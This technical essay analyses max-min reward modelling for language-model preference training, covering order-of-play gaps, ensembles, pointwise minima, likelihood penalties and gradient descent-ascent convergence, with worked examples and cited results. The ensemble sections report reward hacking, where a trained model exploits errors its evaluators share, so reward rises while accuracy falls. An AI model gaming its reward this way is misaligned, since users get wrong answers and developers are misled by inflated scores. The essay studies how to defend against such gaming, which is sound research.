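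Extra width isn't always necessary. *Convex Geometry and Duality of Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2020) shows that the set of outputs one ReLU unit can produce on a dataset is nonconvex in general but convex for some datasets, such as those with a diagonal data matrix.

### What widening costs

A wider network can average rejected networks as well as plausible ones, and some averages of rejected networks fit the data well enough to pass. Suppose one reward function gives two comparisons score differences of 2 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 2. Each function has an average loss of 0.41. Averaging the two functions gives both comparisons a difference of 1, which lowers the average loss to 0.313. With a threshold of 0.313, as in the two-feature example, the averaged function passes even though both original functions fail.

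Widening the class can lower the guaranteed score without closing any gap. Suppose both rejected functions score a new response A at 0, while the only plausible function in the narrow class scores it at 1. With the narrow class, "always A" guarantees 1. The wider class also admits the average of the rejected functions, which scores A at 0, so the guarantee falls to 0. The order gap is zero with either class.

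Widening the network can even create a gap. Suppose the only plausible narrow network scores both A and B at 1. Doubling the width might add two plausible networks that score A and B at (1, 0) and (0, 1), each the average of two rejected narrow networks, but still be too little to represent the average of these two. The policy-first value then falls from 1 to 1/2, while the reward-first value stays at 1. The gap of 1/2 equals the fall in the policy-first value, so the bound above can't be improved.

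The gap can't stay large through every widening, though. If the policy player can always choose the baseline at no penalty, the guarantee never falls below 0. So when each wider class contains the average that the previous one lacked, the gaps after successive widenings add up to no more than the original guarantee. But the gap may become small only at an impractical width, and little of the guarantee may be left by then. A network wide enough to assign any scores to any set of responses could give the lowest possible score to every response that nobody compared.

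The lower guarantee from a wider class isn't necessarily worse, because the narrow class's guarantee holds only if the true reward is in that class. If the true reward is one of the averages that widening adds, that guarantee doesn't hold. A developer with good reason to trust the narrow class gives up a higher guarantee by widening it, but one who chose it for convenience may be correcting an error.

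To allow averages of plausible networks but not of rejected ones, the developer can build the reward model as k parallel branches, average their scores, and apply the likelihood threshold to each branch separately instead of to the average. Every reward the network can compute is then an average of plausible narrow networks. The policy-first guarantee doesn't change, and the gap is at most 1/(8kβ). In the example with losses of 0.41, both branches would fail the threshold, so the reward player couldn't use their average. Training takes more compute because all k branches must score every response, but the trained policy is still a single model.

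Ordinary training benefits from branches in a similar way. *Deep Neural Networks with Multi-Branch Architectures Are Less Non-Convex* (Zhang, Shao and Salakhutdinov, 2018) studies classifiers that average the outputs of I branches. It compares the lowest achievable loss under a limit on the weights with the value of the dual problem. The difference, divided by a measure of how far the worst single branch is from convex, is at most 2/I. This result concerns one player minimising a loss, so it supports the general idea but doesn't bound the order gap.

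### The pointwise minimum

A developer with several trained reward models could also give each response the lowest score any of them assigns. If the baseline is worth 0, this pointwise minimum is the worst reward for every policy, so the order of play no longer matters and ordinary training on the minimum solves the problem.

The drawback is extra pessimism. In the first two-response example, every policy got 0 under this rule, although the even mix guarantees 1/2. The table compares three ways of using a list of reward models. In its last column, nine of ten reward models score A at 1, the other scores it at 0, and all ten score S at 0.6.

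| Value of the best policy, by rule | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0, 0.6) and (0, 1, 0.6) | Ten reward models, responses A and S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight mean | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Max-min over the list | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Pointwise minimum | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The mean isn't pessimistic enough in the last column, because it favours A, which earns 0 if the tenth reward model is right. The pointwise minimum loses nothing in the last two columns, because the best policy there always gives S. For a single prompt, the pointwise minimum gives the best guarantee available to a policy that always gives the same response, as under greedy decoding.

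With more than one prompt, the pointwise minimum can be too pessimistic even for such policies. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and one reward model scores the responses to them at 1 and 0 while another scores them at 0 and 1. A policy that gives these responses earns 1/2 on average under either reward model, but 0 under the pointwise minimum.

Training on the pointwise minimum can produce a poor policy as well as a low value. The minimum is 0 for every response, so with a KL penalty, training leaves the reference policy unchanged. Nothing is lost if the reference policy is the even mix of A and B. But suppose it gives A and B 10 per cent of the time each and otherwise gives a useless response C, which both reward models score at 0. The trained policy then earns 0.1 under either reward model. At β = 0.1, the max-min policy gives C less than 3 per cent of the time and earns 0.49 before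 the penalty.

The best recent results for a minimum rule come from PEPO, the method from *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. PEPO splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a small DPO-style adapter on each. The probability of a response is proportional to the lowest probability that any adapter assigns it, after an adjustment for differences in scale. PEPO can sample from this distribution exactly by drawing a response from one adapter and rejecting it more often when other adapters assign it a low probability. This is slow when the adapters' probabilities differ, so the main experiments take the minimum one token at a time.

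The experiments compare PEPO with DPO plus an imitation term (the loss RPO uses) and with χ²PO, which replaces DPO's penalty with a stronger one. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates against the initial model at each method's best epoch.

| Model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with imitation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

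Two or three ensemble members were enough to prevent the late drop in win rate seen with DPO. Adding more made the results worse for two of the base models, because each member learned from less data. PEPO's theoretical guarantee applies only when every prompt and response has a separate parameter, and it doesn't cover the token-by-token minimum. The comparison also somewhat favours PEPO, because the responses in the dataset came from other language models and the guarantees for the other two methods assume some knowledge of where the responses came from.

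### What ensembles can't fix

Developers used ensembles of reward models before anyone studied the order gap. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), earlier work compared using the ensemble's mean score, its worst-case score and rules that penalise disagreement between the models. Other researchers reduced the computation by giving one shared network several linear output layers, but a later comparison found that separate low-rank adapters resisted reward hacking better than those layers.

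If the reward models share a network with frozen features, the average of their linear output layers is another linear output layer. The set of reward models that meet the usual likelihood threshold is then convex, so there is no order gap to close. However, the models can differ only in how they weigh the same features, so none of them can capture anything the features leave out.

Shared errors are the main limit on ensembles in practice. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on school mathematics problems with a reward averaged from four evaluators, which were the model itself and three others from different developers. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the average reward kept rising. These evaluators were general language models that judged whether an answer was right, not reward models fitted to comparisons, but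 the policy still found errors that averaging did not remove.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measured how much independent information such a group contains. If J judges have equally large errors with average correlation ρ, the variance of their mean error is the same as for J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. In one of their tests, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, no number of judges could be equivalent to more than 1.8 independent ones.

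They also compared six ways of combining five judges, including the mean and the minimum, to choose among 32 candidate answers to each mathematics problem. No rule was clearly better than the plain mean at selecting correct answers. Using all five judges rather than one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The test had only 120 problems and a weak model that rarely answered correctly, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage for the minimum. Selecting among fixed candidates also optimizes less strongly against the judges than training a policy does.

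Disagreement among the judges can't reveal an error they share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding any amount to each response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error. The scores stay the same, so no calculation from the scores alone can tell the two cases apart. To detect a shared error, a developer needs outside evidence, such as new human comparisons or answers that a program can check.

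Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion for policies trained with a KL penalty. If a policy is optimal for the mean of n independently trained reward models, its true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the expected reward model as n grows. The error shrinks like 1/√n. If the expected reward model is wrong, the policy converges to the wrong target. The rate is also not very informative when the penalty is weak. For scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the constant in front of 1/√n can be as large as about 5 billion.

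The average in this theorem gives equal weight to independent training runs, which reduces random error. The average r̄ instead gives weight only to the worst-case rewards of the max-min policy, which ordinary training runs may never produce. An ensemble can therefore have no order gap among its own averages and still omit the plausible reward model under which a given policy scores worst, because finding that model requires a search that targets the policy.

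## Do a likelihood penalty and gradient training solve the same game?

FREEHAND requires such a targeted search for every policy it considers. Because this is impractical, Zhan and colleagues describe a simpler version that replaces the likelihood threshold with a penalty for poor fit and trains the policy and the reward model together by gradient steps. The penalty may select a different reward model than the threshold would, and gradient steps may never reach a worst-case reward that is far from the current one. Either problem can occur without an order gap.

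### The practical version

Let L(r) be a reward model's average Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons, and let L_max be the highest loss that the threshold allows. The practical version solves

max over π of min over r of [V(π, r) + λL(r)],

where r ranges over the whole network class and λ is the price of a poor fit. In each training step, the policy player samples a response and makes it more probable in proportion to its score. The reward player lowers the score of one of the policy's responses, raises the score of a baseline response and improves the fit to one randomly chosen comparison.

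The weight on the likelihood penalty is easy to get wrong. Zhan and colleagues' objective sums the loss over all N comparisons, but their gradient formula uses a single random comparison without multiplying its term by N. On average, this makes the penalty N times weaker than in the objective.

### What the penalty changes

For a fixed policy, the threshold gives the worst-case payoff W(π), the lowest V(π, r) among reward models with L(r) ≤ L_max. To compare the penalty with it, subtract the constant λL_max:

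penalty bound = min over r of [V(π, r) + λ(L(r) − L_max)].

The added term is zero or negative for any plausible reward model, so the penalty bound never exceeds W(π), whatever λ is. Even with the best λ, the bound can be lower than W(π).

Suppose the class has two reward models. One has loss 0 and gives the policy a payoff of 1, and the other has loss 1 and gives it a payoff of 0. If the loss limit is 0.5, only the first is plausible, so the true worst-case payoff is 1. The penalty bound is the smaller of 1 − 0.5λ and 0.5λ, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 at λ = 1.

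The penalty can also fail to find the right reward model. If we add a third model with loss 0.5 and payoff 0.8, it just meets the limit and becomes the true worst case.

| Reward model | Loss | Payoff | Payoff + λ × loss, λ = 0.9 | Payoff + λ × loss, λ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True worst case | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Implausible | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The reward player picks the model with the lowest total, which is the implausible model when λ is below 1 and the best fit when λ is above 1. No value of λ makes it pick the true worst case, because when each model is plotted by its loss and payoff, the true worst case lies above the straight line between the other two.

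This penalty gap comes from switching the order of play in a different game, where one player chooses the reward model and the other chooses the penalty weight. The threshold corresponds to choosing the reward model first, since the weight can then grow without bound if the model violates the threshold. The penalty corresponds to choosing the weight first. If the class of reward functions is convex and some member fits better than the threshold requires, the two orders give the same value at the best weight, because V is linear in the reward and L is convex. Neural reward models needn't form such a class.

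However, either the penalty gap or the order gap can be zero while the other is positive. In the example with two reward models, only one is plausible, so the order gap is zero, but the penalty gap is 0.5. In the two-feature example, the order gap is 1/2, but for every policy some λ makes the penalty gap zero. There A scores |w₁|, B scores |w₂|, and a policy's worst case is q, the probability of whichever response it gives less often. Under a penalty, the reward player again uses only that response's feature and picks its weight m to minimise qm + λ ln(1 + e^(−m)). At λ = (1 + e)q, the minimum is at m = 1, where the loss is exactly L_max, so the penalty bound is also q.

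The suitable price differs between the two orders of play. This table gives the values of the penalised game with λL_max subtracted.

| λ | Policy-first value | Reward-first value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.86 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3.72 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The first penalty weight gives the correct policy-first value, and the second gives the correct reward-first value. When both values are computed at the same weight, they differ by 0.21 or 0.70, depending on the weight, so this difference is a poor guide to the order gap of the original game. At λ = 1.86, the reward-first solution scores every response at 0, which leaves the policy with no training signal.

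### Choosing the price

A policy that solves the penalised problem has a guarantee of its own, even if the penalty and threshold disagree. Let π̂ be that policy and r_c the reward model that the penalty selects against a comparison policy π_c. If the true reward r* is in the class, the proof for the threshold carries over with one extra term:

V(π_c, r*) − V(π̂, r*) ≤ [V(π_c, r*) − V(π_c, r_c)] + λ[L(r*) − L(r_c)].

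The penalty weight has to balance the two terms. If it is too low, r_c can fit the data badly and greatly underestimate π_c's reward. If it is too high, even a slightly higher loss for the true reward than for r_c adds a large penalty. In the theory behind RPO, which also penalises poor fit, the weight grows roughly as √N.

Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a likelihood penalty without an adjustable multiplier doesn't guarantee statistical efficiency. Because the likelihood loss is nearly flat around its minimum, moving a reward model's score differences by a small δ from the best fit raises the penalty by roughly λδ², where λ is the multiplier, but can lower the policy's payoff in proportion to δ. The adversary's best deviation shrinks towards zero only if λ increases.

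Kang and Oh instead take pairs of behaviours from the data and penalise the average absolute difference between a reward model's score gaps and those of the best-fitting model. This penalty is proportional to δ, so a fixed weight on it is enough if the weight exceeds a constant that measures how well the data cover the best policy.

A developer who wants to keep the threshold could penalize only loss above the limit, using λ × max(0, L(r) − L_max). Any λ above 1.6 then selects the true worst case among the three reward models in the first table, and a large enough λ does so for any finite list of reward models. But a large λ can make the second approximation, local search, worse.

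### Where gradient training can settle

In the two-feature example with the hard threshold, if training reaches the weights (1, 0) and a policy that always gives A, changing the policy can't raise its payoff, because A scores 1 and B scores 0. A reward model is plausible only if the larger of |w₁| and |w₂| is at least 1. Near (1, 0) the larger is |w₁|, which is also the policy's payoff, so no small change to the weights can lower the payoff and keep the model plausible. Training appears to have converged at a value of 1, but the weights (0, 1) fit the data equally well and give this policy a payoff of 0.

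Longer training doesn't help, because the weights must pass through a point where |w₁| = |w₂| to get from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and no such point meets the threshold.

The pair is a *local saddle point*, meaning that neither player gains by a small change. A game with no global saddle point can still have a local one, because the local test considers only nearby alternatives. If the reward player were restricted to weights with |w₁| larger than |w₂|, "always A" and (1, 0) would be a global saddle point of the restricted game, as "always B" and (0, 1) would be under the opposite restriction. When the reward player can choose from both regions, neither pair is a global saddle point. Zhang and colleagues warn that, in general, accepting a local reply from the second player changes which choice is best for the first.

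Gradient training can't stop at the correct policy. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) proves that the best first move and the reply to it need not form a stationary point, where both gradients are zero. Here the best first move is the even mix. The reward player answers with (1, 0) or (0, 1), either of which scores one response higher, so the policy shifts towards that response. In the threshold game, training can settle only on "always A" or "always B", each with a worst case of 0.

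A penalty replaces the barrier between the regions with a slope, which traps training only if it is steep enough. Against "always A", the reward player gains by shrinking w₁ as long as this lowers the payoff by more than it raises the penalty. If λ is at most 2, this holds until w₁ reaches zero, after which w₂ can grow. If λ is above 2, w₁ stops at ln(λ − 1), or at its cap of 4 if that is lower, and training stays trapped.

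Gradient training can escape the trap and still end on the wrong policy. Suppose λ = 1.86, the penalty coefficient that is exact for the even mix, and the reward model updates much faster than the policy. While the reward is on B, the policy steadily lowers p, the probability of A. A and B become equally good targets for the reward model at p = 1/2, but its current weights remain a local minimum until p falls to about 0.07. With a little noise in the updates, the reward then moves to A and p rises towards 0.93. The policies average out to roughly the even mix over a full cycle, but the last one trained could have a worst case of only about 0.07.

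### Which player should update faster?

A player who fully re-optimises after each small step by the other is in effect playing second. So to approximate policy-first play, the reward model must get close to its global worst case for the current policy before each policy update.

With such a search, training has a global guarantee that doesn't need a convex version space. Let r_t be the worst plausible reward for the policy π_t in round t, and let π̄ be the policy that picks one of the T policies at random for each prompt. Let π* be the best policy in the policy-first order and v its worst-case payoff. For every plausible r,

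V(π̄, r) = average of V(π_t, r) ≥ average of V(π_t, r_t) ≥ average of V(π*, r_t) − regret ≥ v − regret.

Regret is how much more the best fixed policy would have earned per round against the same sequence of reward models. The first inequality holds because r_t is the worst case for π_t, and the last because no plausible reward gives π* less than v. If the search for r_t only comes within ε of the worst case, the guarantee drops by ε.

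Small policy steps keep the regret low. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1 and each update multiplies a response's probability by e^(η × score), then rescales. With the best step size η, a standard bound on the regret after T rounds is √(K/(2T)), where K is the KL divergence of π* from the starting policy. If K is 10, the regret is at most 0.1 after 500 rounds. Reaching 0.1 from a uniform policy over all 500-token responses could take about 290,000 rounds, the same as the earlier bound on the number of reward models in an average.

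Kang and Oh's method has this structure, with a nearly optimal reward response in each round, small policy steps and an averaged policy at the end. Their performance bound requires the reward class to contain the true reward but not to be convex. However, the theory assumes that the reward response has been found, whereas the practical version uses gradient search over neural networks, which can get stuck as in the two-feature example.

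The experiments used simulated robot tasks with 500 or 1,000 comparisons. In eight of sixteen settings, the method succeeded more often than ordinary reward modelling followed by standard offline training. The differences were often large in both directions. With 500 comparisons, the method succeeded 64 per cent of the time on one button-pressing task, compared with 0.3 per cent for the baseline, but only 27 per cent of the time on a sweeping task, compared with 87 per cent for the baseline.

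The guarantee is weaker if the policy is a neural network that takes gradient steps on its weights. Jin and colleagues prove that when the second player is nearly optimal, the first player gets close to a stationary point of its worst-case objective, up to an error that grows with the second player's error. A stationary point in the response probabilities would be optimal because W(π) is concave in them, but W(π) need not be concave in the network's weights, so a stationary point in the weights may not be optimal.

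PET uses the reverse order, with the reward playing first, because Xu and colleagues recompute the best-of-n policy before every gradient step on the reward. A faster reward model would therefore be the wrong choice for PET, as would a faster policy for FREEHAND.

When both players take only gradient steps, the outcome depends on the ratio of their speeds. An example from Jin and colleagues, with the signs changed to match policy-first play, has the payoff x² − 5xy + y². The policy player picks x to raise it and the reward player picks y to lower it. If x comes first, the best reply is y = 2.5x, which leaves a payoff of −5.25x², so the best choice is x = 0. When both players instead take very small gradient steps, with the reward player moving τ times as fast, the pair converges to (0, 0) if τ is above 1, circles it forever if τ is exactly 1, and moves away from it if τ is below 1.

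Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, prove a general version. For each strict local solution in which the faster player moves second, there is a finite ratio above which training that starts nearby converges to it. Other stationary points become unstable at high enough ratios. But the convergence result requires starting nearby, and a strict local saddle point is stable at every ratio. Speeding up the reward model also can't move training away from the trap at (1, 0), because neither player can improve locally there.

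The necessary step-size ratio may also be impractical. *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent* (2022) notes that the ratio recommended by earlier theory tends to infinity for general nonconvex games, while developers of image generators often use similar step sizes for both networks. It also cites evidence that a smaller ratio can generalise better.

More recent results are no more encouraging:

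- Mourrat (2026), in *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, constructs a game with a single saddle point that equal-speed training circles forever from some starting points. Each player's own problem satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, under which gradient steps against a fixed opponent always reach the global optimum. A close enough start does guarantee convergence, and so do modified methods with enough separation between the speeds.
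- *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (2026) covers games where only the second player's problem satisfies this condition. As its title states, training with noisy gradients converges more slowly than the best possible method, in an analysis that allows the speed ratio to be tuned to the problem.
- For general nonconvex games, the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes convergence from a nearby start as the best one can hope for.

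Training one player faster than the other may not be enough for convergence, even in very simple games. V is linear in the policy's probabilities and in the reward model's scores, and the simplest payoff of this kind is xy. With this payoff, training both players at equal speed circles the saddle point forever, as Mourrat recalls, and the same calculation gives closed loops at every other speed ratio. Averaging the policies over time helps here, as does the extragradient method, which takes a trial step and then updates with the gradient found there.

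No efficient method is likely to work in every case. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) proves that deciding whether even an approximate global saddle point exists is NP-hard. It also proves that finding an approximate local saddle point is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class whose hardest problems have no known efficient algorithms.

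### Checks on a trained policy

The most direct check is to freeze the policy and restart the reward search from many initialisations:

1. Sample a fixed set of responses from the policy and from the baseline.
2. Lower the policy's payoff by gradient steps on the reward model, starting from many different weights. Some starts should be deliberately hostile, such as reward models first trained on made-up comparisons that the policy's usual responses lose. The search itself should use only the real comparisons.
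3. Discard any reward model whose loss on the real comparisons exceeds L_max.
4. Measure the payoff under the remaining reward models on fresh responses, and keep the lowest.

In the two-feature example, half of all random starts have |w₂| larger than |w₁|, and these all lead to a reward model that gives "always A" a payoff of 0. Ten restarts would miss it only about once in a thousand times. In general, if 100 independent restarts find nothing worse, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of such starts lead to anything worse. This doesn't rule out a worse reward model that almost no start leads to. Restarts from a single pretrained network may also be too similar to count as independent.

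Varying λ during this search also helps, if the developer records the loss and payoff of each reward model found. If a small change in λ makes the loss jump from well above L_max to well below it, the penalty may be skipping plausible reward models with losses in between, like the one in the first table. The developer can then search that range with a penalty on excess loss only.

The other check takes the payoff of a new policy trained against the frozen reward model and subtracts the lowest payoff that the restarts found for the original policy. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis use this difference, the *Nash gap*, to measure convergence. It is zero exactly at a saddle point. If both searches succeed, it is never smaller than the order gap, because the first payoff is at least the reward-first value and the second is at most the policy-first value.

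| Trained pair in the two-feature example | Best policy's payoff under the reward model | Policy's worst-case payoff | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A, weights (1, 0), local search only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always A, weights (1, 0), with restarts | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Even mix, weights (1, 0), with restarts | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The local search missed (0, 1), which makes the first row look like perfect convergence. The last row is the correct policy-first solution, although its Nash gap is well above zero. Replacing the single reward model with the average of the two that the restarts found brings the Nash gap to zero, which confirms that the even mix is optimal.

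Incomplete searches make the Nash gap look too small, because they overestimate the policy's worst-case reward or underestimate the reward the best policy could get. A large measured gap is therefore reliable evidence that the pair isn't a saddle point, apart from sampling error. How much a small gap can be trusted depends on how thorough both searches were.
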